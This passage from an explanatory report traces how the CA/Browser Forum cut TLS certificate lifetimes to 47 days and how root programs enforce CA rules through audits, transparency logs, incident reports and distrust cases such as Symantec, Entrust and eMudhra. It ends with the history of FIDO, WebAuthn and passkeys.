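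By leaving the drafting to Apple, CAs also gave up the exact text that comes with a ballot and the chance to question it before voting. Apple instead published a short support article and emailed the Forum's list. In May 2020, Adriano Santoni (2020), in *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates*, was still asking Apple to confirm publicly that a longer-lived certificate would breach its root policy, because nobody could infer this from the announcement. Another participant (*Upcoming limits on trusted certificates*, 2020) asked Apple to put the limit in its published policy, since some might otherwise wonder whether the email was official.

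Apple's rule did not cover the reuse of old domain checks. In April 2021, the Forum cut the limit on that reuse to 398 days as well. Purvis (2021), in *Results of Voting*, counted 24 of 26 issuers in favour.

### How the limit became 47 days

Google then announced a plan to reduce the limit to 90 days, either through a Forum ballot or in a future update of its own policy. In October 2024, Apple published a draft ballot that would reduce the limit to 45 days by 2027 (Security Boulevard, *Apple releases draft ballot to shorten certificate lifespan to 45 days*, 2024). The draft changed to 47 days in November, a revision that Soroko and Callan discussed on Sectigo's podcast (*Root Causes 442*, 2024).

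The extra two days come from the way Apple built the number. Davidson breaks it down as one long month (31 days), half a month to spare (15 days) and one more day for safety. Someone who renews once a month then has about two weeks to fix a failed renewal. The two intermediate limits follow a similar pattern:

- 200 days is the longest possible six months (184 days), plus 15, plus 1;
- 100 days is the longest possible three months (92 days), plus 7, plus 1.

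The rules also recommend staying a day under each limit. Random Number Digest's *April 2025* (2025) predicted that almost all CAs would cap their certificates at 199 days and later at 46.

The formal discussion began on 28 January 2025 and lasted 66 days, although the bylaws require only seven. HARICA raised the most detailed objections in Wilson's thread. It proposed reducing the maximum certificate lifetime to 100 days and no lower, and reaching that limit in March 2030. It also suggested that browsers first show a warning for long certificates, as they had for sites without encryption, so that CAs would not have to persuade website owners on their own. Gable replied that five years was needlessly slow because most sites already had a way to get certificates and only had to use it more often.

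HARICA also objected to the new limit on the reuse of domain checks, which was to fall to 10 days. Gable defended the limit by again adding the reuse period to the certificate lifetime. If both are 398 days, he argued, an attacker who briefly controls a site can hold valid certificates for it for nearly 800 days, while most people would assume the danger lasts only half as long. He also said that a fresh check takes seconds with automation.

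Neither side had good figures on cost. Zacharopoulos admitted that they could only make assumptions about it, and on 11 February he proposed that all CAs send their customers a common set of questions and report back in three months. Voting started less than two months later. Wilson thought the unknowns would remain until the Forum began to reduce lifetimes, and that the gaps between the steps left time to change course with another ballot.

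The CAs got more time. HARICA's objections refer to 47-day certificates in 2028, but the version that went to a vote introduces them in March 2029. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) lists HARICA among the 25 issuers in favour. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted yes.

The last column below adds the two limits together. It gives the longest time for which a certificate could outlive the domain check behind it:

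| Rule | Longest lifetime | Longest reuse of a domain check | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| From March 2018 | 825 days | 825 days | 1,650 days |
| After the April 2021 ballot took effect | 398 days | 398 days | 796 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 400 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 57 days |

Five issuers abstained, and the security researcher Scott Helme published the reasons that four of them gave. IdenTrust saw no proven benefit for certificates in which the CA also verifies the organisation behind the domain. Japan Registry Services was unsure that the timetable was realistic. Taiwan's TWCA found the last step from 100 to 47 days too drastic, and SECOM could not justify to its customers a limit of 47 days instead of 90. Helme disagreed with most of these reasons, arguing that manual renewal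 is already impractical at 90 days, so going down to 47 makes no real difference.

### The 200-day limit so far

The first step took effect on 15 March 2026. SSL.com had switched four days early, according to an update to its page *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*. It now issues certificates for 198 days, and its customers' annual terms and bills have not changed. DigiCert had also promised its customers that more frequent replacement would not cost them more, because they pay by annual subscription. That promise covers only the price of the certificate, not the hours that a customer's staff spend installing it.

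It is too early to judge how well websites are coping, and the spring of 2027 will be a harder test than 2026. SSL.com's first 198-day certificates expired on about 25 September 2026, so many operators are only now facing their first early renewal. Others have not yet met the new limit. A site that got a 398-day certificate on 14 March 2026 can keep it until mid-April 2027, when the limit will already be 100 days. That site will skip the 200-day stage, which was meant to give it practice, and go from about one renewal a year to about four.

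### Why the issuers stopped voting no

Issuer support rose from 4% on Ballot 185 in February 2017 to 100% of the votes cast on SC-081v3 in April 2025, partly because different issuers voted. Of the 24 issuers that opposed Ballot 185, ten voted for SC-081v3 (counting Sectigo as Comodo), three abstained and eleven do not appear in the later results. Cisco, for example, had moved to the consumer class by 2019. Let's Encrypt, the only issuer in favor in 2017, is also missing from the 2025 count. There are three plausible reasons why the ten issuers changed their votes.

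The simplest explanation is that automation made renewal easy. Alden objected in 2017 that many of Comodo's customers lacked the expertise, staff or automation to cope, an objection that weakens as automation spreads. Davidson reports that customers who automate often choose to replace their certificates more frequently than required. However, the issuers did not claim in 2025 that the move to automation was complete. HARICA still had customers with old systems who would need to find money and hire consultants. Supporters of the ballot partly agreed. One of them, Amir Omidi, argued that large companies would never make automation a priority until something forced them to.

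The second explanation is that the browser makers could act alone, so resistance had become pointless. The timing supports this. Only 35% of issuers voted for SC22 in September 2019, but 92% voted for the shorter reuse of domain checks in April 2021. Automation cannot have improved that much in 19 months, and the main event in between was Apple's decision. The comparison is imperfect because the 2021 ballot required a smaller change. Sites were already renewing every year, and checking the domain each time added little work. Google's warning in 2017 had also failed to persuade the issuers, but perhaps they took such warnings seriously only after Apple had shown that a browser maker would act alone.

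CAs also sell tools for managing renewals, and these become more valuable as renewals become more frequent. Sectigo's *CA/Browser Forum passes ballot to reduce SSL/TLS certificates to 47 day maximum* (2025), which announced the result, describes the company as a leader in automated certificate management. DigiCert's post on the new schedule ends with its own automation products. A commercial motive fits Sectigo's record particularly well, since it voted no in 2017 and yes in 2019, then endorsed the 2025 ballot. Sectigo changed its position before Apple's rule, so that rule cannot have caused the change. But a commercial motive doesn't explain why so many other issuers changed their votes after 2019, unless they all entered the same business at about the same time.

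The browsers' power to act alone probably explains most of the change, because it is the only one of the three explanations that fits the sudden shift after 2019. Automation made the new rule practical to follow, and selling management tools gave some of the largest CAs a reason to welcome it. Support for shorter lifetimes also extends beyond website certificates. In October 2025, issuers voted 7 to 0, with two abstentions, to cut the limit for certificates that identify software makers from 39 months to 460 days, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025). Microsoft proposed that ballot and was the only certificate consumer to vote, so the result is also consistent with CAs giving way to a powerful root program.

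Better evidence could distinguish the three explanations. If automation was decisive, the CAs whose customers had automated most should have changed their votes first. CAs could help test this by publishing the share of their certificates that software renews. If sales mattered most, the early supporters should be the CAs that earned the most from management tools. The effect of browser makers' power is harder to isolate, because a browser maker could impose almost any rule the Forum considers. The best test would be a ballot on a rule that is expensive for CAs to follow, that automation does little to make cheaper, and that no browser maker has threatened to adopt alone. If many CAs voted against it, that would suggest their support in 2025 reflected resignation more than agreement.

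## Enforcing the baseline: audits, public incident reports and removal from browsers

Because the bylaws of the CA/Browser Forum give it no regulatory power, root programs have to enforce its rules. Mozilla requires every CA in its root store to comply with the Baseline Requirements, and Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy Archive* sets the same condition for Chrome. Both companies apply this requirement even to CAs that never joined the Forum and so had no vote on its rules.

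A CA uses its root key to sign intermediate certificates, whose keys then sign website certificates. Mozilla's *Improving the Quality of Publicly Trusted Intermediate CA Certificates with Enhanced Oversight* (2021) counts nearly 3,000 intermediates under about 150 roots. Root programs rely on auditors, public logs, software, rival CAs and outsiders to find faults among the intermediates.

A failure at the Indian CA eMudhra got past all of these checks for nearly 18 months. According to Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026), eight of the company's intermediates had private keys smaller than 256. These keys should have been random numbers more than 100 digits long, but one was 4. Anyone could find a key by trying at most 255 values and then sign a certificate for any domain.

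The cause was a script that eMudhra's staff wrote to move keys between two makers' security hardware on 30 April 2025. One line in it kept only the first byte of each key, as iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reports. Keys of this type have 48 bytes. A researcher known as Wayne reported the problem on 17 October 2026.

### The yearly audit

A CA needs an audit before Mozilla admits it and at least once a year afterwards. The audits must cover every intermediate certificate that can issue website or email certificates, with no gaps between audit periods. They start when the CA creates a key and end only when Mozilla stops trusting that key.

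CAs can choose between two audit schemes. WebTrust has separate audits for general practice, network security and the Baseline Requirements, and its auditors must be on a list kept by the Canadian accountants' body, CPA Canada. The other scheme uses criteria from the European standards body ETSI, and its auditors must belong to a council of accredited assessment bodies.

The CA hires and pays its auditor, so an auditor known for being strict may lose clients to a more lenient one. Mozilla has some protection against this because it can reject an auditor or make the CA pay for a second audit by a different firm.

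Auditors can check things that other outsiders cannot see, such as who may enter the room where a CA's keys are kept and whether staff follow the written procedures. But they test a CA against a list of criteria, so they can easily miss a fault that is not on the list. eMudhra's weak keys went unnoticed in two yearly WebTrust audits. The company admitted that its procedure did not test the strength of the keys or compare the certified key with the one it had originally generated. It also pointed out that the Baseline Requirements do not include such a check.

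Mozilla uses software to read the auditors' letters and flag any intermediate certificates missing from them, but the software cannot assess how thorough an audit was. For audit periods that start on or after 1 July 2027, Mozilla will therefore also require a more detailed report on what the auditor tested, how and when, and the results. CAs must provide this report within 30 days if Mozilla asks. It will help Mozilla judge the auditor's work, but it can stay confidential, so the public mostly will not be able to do the same.

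### Public logs and automated checks

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that record certificates as CAs issue them. The CA first sends a draft, called a precertificate, to several logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which the CA normally puts into the final certificate. Chrome and Safari accept only certificates that are in more than one log. *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024) puts the two browsers' combined market share at over 90%, so almost all websites need logged certificates.

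A domain's owner can watch the logs for certificates it did not order. If this system had existed in 2011, browsers would have refused DigiNotar's false Google certificate unless its holder logged it, and Google could then have seen it. The logs also make it harder for a CA to hide a mistake. Mozilla treats a faulty precertificate as misissuance even if the CA never issues the final certificate.

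The logs have not included every certificate. Certera's *Chrome Policy Update 2026* told DigiCert's customers to look for certificates missing from the logs, because DigiCert would log all its public website certificates from 1 June 2026, ahead of Google's deadline. Many programs other than browsers never check the logs.

This second gap matters for eMudhra. Before Google blocked the six affected intermediates for websites (the other two were for signing software), it found no website certificates from them in the logs, according to The New Indian Express's *How a flaw in eMudhra's digital keys raised concerns over internet security* (2026). That is good evidence that nobody attacked Chrome or Safari users this way. But somebody who forged a certificate to attack an app or a server would have had no reason to log it. The researchers quoted in Biometric Update's *eMudhra cryptographic failure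 raises questions about digital identity trust* do not know whether this happened.

Linters are programs that check a certificate's contents against the rules. They can spot a missing field, a forbidden algorithm or a lifetime that is too long, and a CA can run one before it issues the certificate. The Forum has made linting compulsory, as The Hacker News' *Google Chrome to Distrust Two Certificate Authorities Over Compliance and Conduct Issues* (2025) reports. A linter cannot detect that a correctly formatted certificate belongs to the wrong person. The Forum now also addresses that risk by requiring CAs to check control of a domain from several places on the internet, since an attacker who diverts traffic near one of them probably cannot divert it near all of them.

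A linter also finds only the faults its developers thought of. Wayne found the weak keys by running a check against the Common CA Database (CCADB), a shared register in which CAs must disclose their intermediates. Anyone could have run the same check in 2025, because the certificates were public and testing for keys below 256 takes a laptop less than a second.

### Incident reports

Mozilla treats every breach of its policy, however small, as an incident. The CA must publish a report with a timeline, the number of certificates affected, the cause and a list of remedies with due dates. It must then answer questions until the case is closed. Most of this takes place on Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker, where anyone, including competitors, can join in. Serious vulnerabilities also go through a restricted channel.

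CAs also use Mozilla's Bugzilla to report breaches of a single browser maker's own rules. In July 2026 Google told the Spanish CA Firmaprofesional that some of its intermediate certificates broke a rule in Chrome's policy on keeping website certificates separate from other kinds. Google named six examples, and Firmaprofesional then had to search for the rest and explain the breach in a public report (Mozilla Bugzilla, 2026).

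The reports are less useful for finding a cause that the CA itself has not understood. eMudhra had appeared on the tracker in June 2025, about five weeks after it made the weak keys. Its rival Sectigo had noticed that the revocation lists for six new eMudhra intermediates had invalid signatures. Sectigo's first email went unread in eMudhra's quarantine folder. After a second email, eMudhra replaced the lists in about 11 hours. It explained that someone had selected the wrong keys by hand, and promised to automate the step. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2025) shows the case closed as fixed in July.

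The intermediate whose private key was 4 was one of the six, according to NDTV Profit's *eMudhra Shares Crash 20%*. eMudhra's script had left it with two sets of keys, one strong and one weak, with similar labels. Staff probably signed the first revocation lists with the strong keys, which didn't match the certificates because those contained the weak ones. This is an inference from the two incidents, and eMudhra's 2025 report does not mention a second set. If so, eMudhra fixed the mismatch by signing the lists again with the weak keys. Nobody in the discussion asked where the non-matching keys had come from.

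The public record is more useful for showing whether a CA learns from its mistakes. In November 2025 eMudhra filed another report on Mozilla Bugzilla (2025) because it had missed Mozilla's seven-day deadline for disclosing some issuing CAs. The cause was again a manual process with no proper check. A root program that compares these reports can see a recurring problem that a single report would not reveal.

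### Revocation deadlines

When a CA finds a faulty certificate, the Baseline Requirements oblige it to revoke the certificate within 24 hours in the most serious cases, such as a compromised key, and within five days in most others. These deadlines apply even to harmless formatting errors. CAs have a commercial reason to miss the deadlines, because customers who have usually done nothing wrong must replace their certificates within days or their websites will stop working.

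Mozilla grants no exceptions to the revocation deadlines. Since September 2025 it has required CAs to warn customers about the deadlines, contractually require them to cooperate, and keep a plan for mass revocation, which the auditor must evaluate. A CA that expects to miss a deadline has to explain publicly what harm revocation would do to third parties, and the delay goes into its next audit statement. Mozilla may remove a CA from its root store for repeated delays without good reason.

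A strict rule is useful even for harmless errors because it can show that a CA is unable to replace certificates before a break-in makes replacement urgent. A CA that cannot replace 20,000 certificates over a missing field probably cannot replace them after a break-in either.

Revocation protects users only if their software checks for it. eMudhra revoked its eight intermediates within 14 hours, but Google blocked the six website intermediates in Chrome before then. Google received Wayne's report at 18:05 UTC and had the block in place by 19:45, according to NDTV Profit. On Macs, however, the command-line tools curl and git kept trusting the certificates until Apple updated the system, iTnews reports.

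### Symantec and Entrust

Browsers distrust a CA only as a last resort, and Symantec was the largest CA they distrusted. On 23 March 2017 Ryan Sleevi of Google wrote in a public post that Chrome's team had been investigating Symantec since January. The inquiry began with 127 certificates and grew to at least 30,000, issued over several years. Symantec had not properly supervised the outside partners it allowed to validate applicants. Symantec called the claims exaggerated. It accepted that the 127 certificates were faulty but said they had harmed no one.

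Google first proposed to shorten the accepted lifetime of Symantec's certificates in stages. After months of public argument, it published a final plan in September 2017. Chrome 66, in April 2018, would reject certificates that Symantec had issued before June 2016, and Chrome 70, in October 2018, would reject all certificates from Symantec's old systems. By the time Google published the plan, Symantec had agreed to sell its certificate business to DigiCert, which issued replacements from its own systems. Mozilla planned the same steps but postponed the last one in October 2018 because more than 1% of the top million websites still had not switched.

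In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificates from Entrust later that year. It cited six years of compliance failures, broken promises to improve and "the absence of tangible, measurable progress" (9to5Google, *Chrome will distrust CA certificates from Entrust later this year*, 2024). Mozilla had published a long list of Entrust's incidents from that spring. In one of them, Entrust had issued more than 26,000 certificates without a required link to its policy document, and at first declined to revoke them. Google objected to how Entrust behaved after its mistakes, and did not claim that an attacker had used any of the company's certificates.

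Chrome would continue to accept Entrust's existing certificates until they expired and refuse only new ones. Google first set the cut-off at 31 October 2024, then moved it to 11 November. RestorePrivacy's *Google Chrome to Stop Loading Sites Using Entrust Certificates in November* explains that Chrome dates each certificate by the earliest log timestamp in it. This is sensible because the CA writes the certificate's own start date and could backdate it, whereas the timestamps come from the logs.

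Website owners thus had about four months to find another CA, and no site broke on the cut-off day just because it had an Entrust certificate. Apple and Mozilla also distrusted Entrust. According to press reports in SoylentNews' *Chrome will distrust CA certificates from Entrust later this year*, the company said it was disappointed and committed to the business. However, it sold its public certificate business to Sectigo in early 2025.

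### Distrust in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Google used almost the same words about two smaller CAs, Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom and Hungary's Netlock. Chrome rejects certificates that either company issued after 31 July 2025. Apple had already distrusted one of Netlock's roots in November 2024, according to The Hacker News.

Browsers also remove roots for reasons other than punishment. Browser makers dropped DigiCert's oldest roots in April 2026, but DigiCert had announced this itself in 2023 and had been issuing certificates from newer roots since 2020, according to Cloudflare's *DigiCert Legacy Root (G1) distrust by major browsers*.

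eMudhra's case began as an emergency and then turned into a judgement on the company. Each root program made its own decision:

| Root program | Blocked the eight intermediates | Next steps |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 17 October 2026 | Root above the weak keys due to leave Chrome by 27 October; older certificates may run until they expire |
| Mozilla | 17 October | Same root removed on 20 October; older certificates may run until they expire |
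| Apple | 19 October | End of trust in all eMudhra's certificates set for 30 November, according to eMudhra |
| Microsoft | 20 October | Removal of all ten remaining eMudhra roots set to start on 16 November |

eMudhra at first said that its other intermediates were safe. It later withdrew that assurance and revoked eight more, because it found that their keys had passed through the ordinary memory of a computer outside the protected hardware. By then its board had decided, on 22 October, to leave the global website certificate business, as The Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* reports. The company estimated that its customers would have to replace about 30,000 certificates.

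The penalty was severe for the certificate business but much less so for the company as a whole, which earned only about 1% of its revenue from certificates. Its shares still fell by 20%. For a firm like this, damage to its reputation in other markets may be a bigger deterrent than removal from a root store.

### How often CAs break the rules

*Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* (2018), by Deepak Kumar and colleagues, is the best-known measurement of how often certificates break the rules. The researchers built ZLint, a linter that checks certificates against the Baseline Requirements and the underlying technical standard, and ran it on the browser-trusted certificates in Censys, a database of internet scans. Errors had become far rarer since 2012, and only 0.02% of certificates issued in 2017 had one.

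Most of the improvement came from a few very large CAs that almost never made formatting mistakes, while many small CAs still made them regularly. Kumar and colleagues also found that CAs with more errors tended to have other management problems, which supports treating small faults as a warning, as the root programs do.

*A Call to Reconsider Certification Authority Authorization (CAA)* (2024) looks for a different fault, a certificate from a CA that the domain's owner has not authorised. The researchers collected more than 5.4 million certificates from the logs between 13 and 26 June 2024, then looked up every domain name in each certificate to see which CAs the owner permitted. Certificates do not appear in the logs immediately, and an owner can change the CAA record in the meantime, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate and not proof that the CA broke a rule. Two weeks of data also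 cannot show a trend, so the study does not directly continue Kumar's series.

Neither method would have detected the eMudhra failure. The weak intermediates endangered every domain on the web, but they had issued no website certificates, so they didn't affect any misissuance rate. A low rate suggests that routine work is done well, but it is a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters.

Measuring how long faults go unnoticed and who finds them would be more informative. Sectigo spotted eMudhra's bad revocation lists after five days, while the weak keys lasted nearly 18 months. Outsiders found both faults. The incident reports on Bugzilla contain the dates, so a researcher could compile the same figures for every CA.

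### Rule-maker, judge and competitor

Critics can point to the power this system gives a few companies. Google votes on the Baseline Requirements, adds its own rules, decides which CAs have broken them and removes offenders from Chrome. It also runs its own CA, Google Trust Services, which competes with the CAs Google judges.

Google can set rules alone on much more than certificate lifetimes, where Apple set the example. In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, Google announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting CA keys of a widely used type called P-256, to prepare for attacks by quantum computers. Mozilla still lists P-256 as acceptable. Version 1.8 of Chrome's policy (Google, 2026) also requires all existing CAs to support automation, which earlier versions required only of new applicants. Google's own CA already issues certificates automatically, so it has little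 to change to comply.

Google's *moving forward together* defends putting Chrome-only rules in Chrome's own policy on the grounds that some CAs follow the Baseline Requirements without wanting a place in Chrome. That is a fair reason for a separate policy, but it is little help to a CA that sells website certificates, which can hardly refuse to be in Chrome.

The browser makers have a better answer on distrust. The evidence against Entrust was on a public tracker before Google acted, and anyone could check it. Apple and Mozilla reached the same conclusion, and Mozilla has no CA business to protect. A browser maker that removed a sound CA to help its own would also show its users error pages on working websites. Competition law sets limits too, especially if rivals decide together to exclude a CA.

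The appeals process is the weak point, because Mozilla may remove a CA "at any time and for any reason" and an appeal goes to a committee inside Mozilla. Urgent cases leave no time for a slower process, as when Chrome blocked eMudhra's website intermediates within two hours of the report. But Entrust had four months between the announcement and the cut-off, and Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock had about two. An outside panel could review such a decision in that time without leaving users exposed, at least if its opinion were only advisory.

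### Whether a CA can be too large to remove

A browser maker that rejects a widely used CA breaks a large part of the web for its users. This slowed enforcement against Symantec. More than a year and a half passed between Google's first post and Chrome 70, and Mozilla had to wait even longer. A large CA could reasonably expect more patience than a small one, and might take less care as a result.

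But browsers did eventually stop trusting Symantec, and Google has since adopted a gentler method. As it did with Entrust, Chrome rejects only certificates issued after a cut-off date, so older ones keep working and customers leave as theirs expire. Until then, users still rely on a CA that the browser maker no longer considers fit, which is acceptable if the CA was careless but not if its private keys have leaked.

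Shorter certificate lifetimes will change this trade-off. The last certificate issued before a cut-off can remain in use for 13 months if the maximum lifetime is 398 days, but for less than seven weeks if it is 47 days. Browser makers will therefore be rid of a bad CA much sooner, but its customers will have much less time to find a new one. Sites with automation could probably switch by changing a setting. The rest would all need new certificates within a few weeks, and the replacement CAs would have to cope with the rush.

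Let's Encrypt would be the hardest CA to remove, because it issues more certificates than any other. No browser maker has tried to remove a CA of that size, and it isn't clear that other CAs could take over its volume quickly. Root programs could reduce the disruption by encouraging large sites to keep a second CA ready. This would also make the threat of removal more believable.

### Who may overrule a root program

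Governments have challenged the browser makers' control in two different ways. In 2019 internet providers in Kazakhstan told customers to install a government root certificate, which the authorities used to read encrypted traffic. Mozilla's *Protecting our Users in Kazakhstan* (2019) explains that Firefox and Chrome blocked the certificate even for users who had installed it. The browser makers could refuse to accept the certificate because Kazakhstan had made its demand of users and had no authority over the companies.

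Article 45 of the European Union's eIDAS regulation, on electronic identification, covers "qualified" website certificates, which also vouch for the identity of the site's owner. National authorities decide which companies may issue them. The amended regulation, in force since May 2024, requires browsers to recognise these certificates and display the identity information in a user-friendly way. It also bars any mandatory requirements for the certificates beyond its own.

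Supporters wanted users to be able to see who runs a website, and did not want a few American companies to decide which European issuers are trusted. In 2023, Mozilla and several hundred researchers objected that browsers might have to trust a government-approved CA and be unable to remove it if it failed. As with DigiNotar, a failure at one such CA could affect users everywhere.

The final text is a compromise, and its preamble leaves browser makers free to secure web traffic with the technology they consider most appropriate. A website could satisfy both sides by using an ordinary certificate from an issuer on the browser's own list for encryption and a separate qualified certificate for the identity display. The root program would then keep control over the certificate that protects the connection.

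Article 45a also lets a browser maker take precautions against a qualified certificate if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or a loss of integrity. The browser maker must notify the European Commission and the national supervisor, and the supervisor investigates. If the supervisor decides not to withdraw the issuer's status, it asks the browser maker to end the precautions.

eMudhra's weak keys would easily have met that test, because the breach was plain and concerned particular certificates. Google's reasons for removing Netlock, an EU company, would fit it less well. Google complained of a pattern of failures and broken promises, while Article 45a speaks of concerns about "an identified certificate or set of certificates". If courts read those words narrowly, a browser maker could act at once on a qualified certificate with a broken key, but would have to leave it to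 a national supervisor to deal with an issuer that keeps making small mistakes and does not learn from them.

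## Agreeing on one login standard: from security keys to passkeys

The FIDO Alliance's members started with two designs for safer logins. They published both and then, with the W3C, merged most of the work into one web standard. In 2022 Apple, Google and Microsoft agreed to copy users' passkeys between devices. Copying made passkeys practical for people who lose or replace their phones, but it removed the guarantee that a private key never leaves the hardware that created it.

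### How a passkey login works

A passkey uses the same kind of key pair as a website's certificate, with the roles reversed. The user holds the private key, and the website checks the signature. Registration happens once for each site:

1. The website asks the browser to create a passkey for its domain name.
2. The user approves with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. The device checks this itself and never sends the fingerprint to the website.
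3. The device generates a new key pair for that domain. It keeps the private key and sends the public key to the website, which stores it with the user's account.

Each later login takes four steps:

1. The website sends a challenge, which is a fresh random number.
2. The browser looks up the domain name of the page it is connected to and offers only passkeys that belong to that domain.
3. The user unlocks the device, which signs data that include the challenge and the site's address.
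4. The website checks the signature with the stored public key, and checks that the challenge is the one it just sent.

Because the challenge is new each time, nobody can record one login and replay it later. A thief who steals the website's database gets only public keys, which he cannot use to log in. Since each site has its own key pair, a website with poor security cannot expose its users' accounts on other sites.

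A passkey can cover a site's subdomains, so a bank can use the same one on its home page and its login page. According to *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the broadest domain a passkey can cover is one level below a public ending such as ".com", so no passkey can work for every ".com" site.

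### One phishing attempt against three kinds of login

Suppose a bank's website is at bank.example. A fraudster registers bank-login.example, gets a valid certificate for it and copies the bank's login page. He emails a link to a customer, who clicks on it. While the customer is on the fake page, the fraudster's server is connected to the real bank and can pass messages between the customer and the bank.

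If the bank requires only a password, the customer types it into the fake page and the fraudster enters it on the real one. The fraudster can also reuse the password later and try it on the customer's other accounts.

If the bank also texts a code, the attacker has to work faster. He enters the stolen password at the real bank, which texts a code to the customer. She was expecting a code, so she types it into the fake page, and he forwards it before it expires. The code works only once, but one login is enough for him to move money. Temoshok and colleagues do not consider any code that users type in to be phishing-resistant, because it isn't tied to a particular connection.

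If the customer uses a passkey, the fraudster can still get a genuine challenge from the bank and forward it to the fake page. But when the page requests a signature from the passkey for bank.example, the browser refuses because the page is at a different domain. The customer has no passkey for the fake page's own domain, and if the fraudster persuades her to create one, the device makes a new key pair that is not registered with the bank. The fraudster gets nothing he can use, even if the customer notices nothing wrong.

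If the bank still accepts passwords, the attacker can easily get around this by using the fake page to say that passkeys are out of order and ask for the password instead.

A harder attack uses a false certificate. The browser relies on a certificate to know which site it is connected to, so Temoshok and colleagues rank this protection below methods that tie the signature to one particular encrypted connection, which work even if an attacker has a false certificate for the real domain. If passkeys had existed in 2011, the attacker with DigiNotar's false Google certificate could have diverted a user's traffic, relayed Google's challenge and received a valid signature. The safety of FIDO's login standard therefore depends on the certificates that the CA/Browser Forum's rules are meant to protect.

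### Why FIDO carried two standards

The founders' design, in which a fingerprint unlocks a key on the user's device, became the Universal Authentication Framework (UAF). It let users log in without a password.

Google, by contrast, had been working with Yubico, which makes security keys, and the chip company NXP on a small device that people would use after typing their password. Google joined FIDO in April 2013. In Engadget's *Google joins the FIDO Alliance, supports its two-factor authentication standard* (2013), Sam Srinivas of Google said that the company would continue this work in a new FIDO working group. The result was Universal 2nd Factor (U2F). According to the FIDO Alliance, the two designs shared a basic philosophy, because in both the user's device issues its own key. They differed mainly in whether people still used a password.

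FIDO did not make its members choose one design, and each side would have had good reason to refuse. Google's design already worked. Yubico wrote on joining that thousands of its keys had proved the specifications, and that it expected more than 200,000 compatible keys to be in use at Google and elsewhere by the end of 2013. Google could have continued without FIDO, and the alliance would have lost the maker of Chrome. The founders had organised the alliance around biometrics and were unlikely to give those up two months after the public launch. Yubico described U2F as a stand-alone offering whose working group would cooperate with UAF's.

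More contributors also made the alliance look less like a way to promote its founders' products. In Dark Reading's *New alliance gaining momentum in push to develop open architecture for authentication*, Michael Barrett of PayPal argued that with so many companies involved, there was little chance of "something weird or proprietary".

The disadvantage fell mainly on websites, because a site that wanted to support both designs had to implement two protocols. FIDO did not announce a certification for servers that work with all of its protocols until 2018, according to Global Security Mag (2018).

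Having separate standards did let Google move quickly. On 21 October 2014 it launched its Security Key, the first deployment of U2F, and Chrome became the first browser to support a FIDO standard, according to the FIDO Alliance's *Google Launches Security Key* (2014). The Alliance published the final specifications seven weeks later, on 9 December, according to Yubico's *FIDO Alliance Publishes Final FIDO 1.0 Specifications* (2014).

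### How the W3C turned the work into one web standard

Support in Chrome alone was not enough, because website owners cannot expect their users to change browsers. Other browser makers had little reason to build an interface they had not helped write.

In November 2015 FIDO therefore submitted its next design, FIDO 2.0, to the W3C. It had never before submitted specifications to an outside standards body, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance submits FIDO 2.0 web API to World Wide Web Consortium*. W3C's *Team Comment on the "FIDO 2.0 Platform Specifications 1.0" Submission* (2015) lists Microsoft, Google, PayPal and Nok Nok Labs as the submitters. PayPal and Nok Nok Labs had founded FIDO around biometrics and Google had brought in U2F, so both camps now supported the same text.

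FIDO gave up some control in return for wider support. Wendy Seltzer of the W3C explained in eWEEK's *W3C WebAuthn to Advance FIDO Protocols for Strong Authentication* that the working group started with FIDO's submission and then dealt with feedback from browser makers and other reviewers. By April 2018 the group had representatives from over 30 member organisations, and the W3C was inviting companies to implement the group's text, now called WebAuthn. The FIDO Alliance (2018) announced this with the support of Chrome, Edge and Firefox. WebAuthn became a full W3C standard in March 2019, more than three years after the submission.

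The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO2 Project* uses the name FIDO2 for WebAuthn together with FIDO's own specification for external devices, the Client-to-Authenticator Protocol (CTAP).

Roughly speaking, the merged standard took its goal from UAF and much of its technical design from U2F. Users could log in without a password, as the founders had wanted. Yubico's *W3C Submission Hints At Strong Future For U2F* called the submitted web interface a superset of U2F's, and CTAP also grew out of U2F. Global Security Mag reported that browsers and services using FIDO2 would work with every security key FIDO had already certified. Google and Yubico could accept the merger more easily because users could keep their existing keys.

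### The lost-phone problem

Apple's Safari was not among the browsers FIDO named in 2018. Apple joined the alliance in February 2020. It did not need to join to build WebAuthn into Safari, since anyone can implement a W3C standard. Its membership mattered more for the next problem, how phones and laptops store keys, because the companies behind the main phone and computer operating systems now all belonged to the alliance.

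A key stored in a phone's hardware is lost with the phone. Someone who lost their only phone, with passkeys for 40 websites on it, would have to recover 40 accounts by some other, usually weaker, method. Websites therefore had to keep those weaker methods, which phishers could still exploit. A user could avoid this by registering a separate security key as a spare, but the FIDO Alliance conceded in *How FIDO Addresses a Full Range of Use Cases* (2022) that most consumers would never buy and carry one. It also admitted that its technology had not reached large-scale adoption among consumers. Andrew Shikiar, the alliance's executive director, called account recovery "the key barrier" to mass adoption.

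In March 2022, the alliance responded by allowing keys to be copied between a user's devices. When a user signs in to an Apple, Google or Microsoft account on a new phone, the company copies the user's keys to it, much as password managers already did with passwords. If the new device comes from a different maker, the old phone can approve the login over Bluetooth. Because Bluetooth has a short range, a distant fraudster cannot pose as the new device.

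Apple had shown a version of this to developers in 2021 under the name "passkeys". In 2022 FIDO still treated that name as other companies' term. On 5 May 2022 Apple, Google and Microsoft announced with the alliance that they would expand support for the common standard, including logins that work across several devices. *Cloud-Biometric Authentication Fortifies FIDO's Multi-Device Credentials*, by Jeremiah Mason of the login company authID, described the plan at the time.

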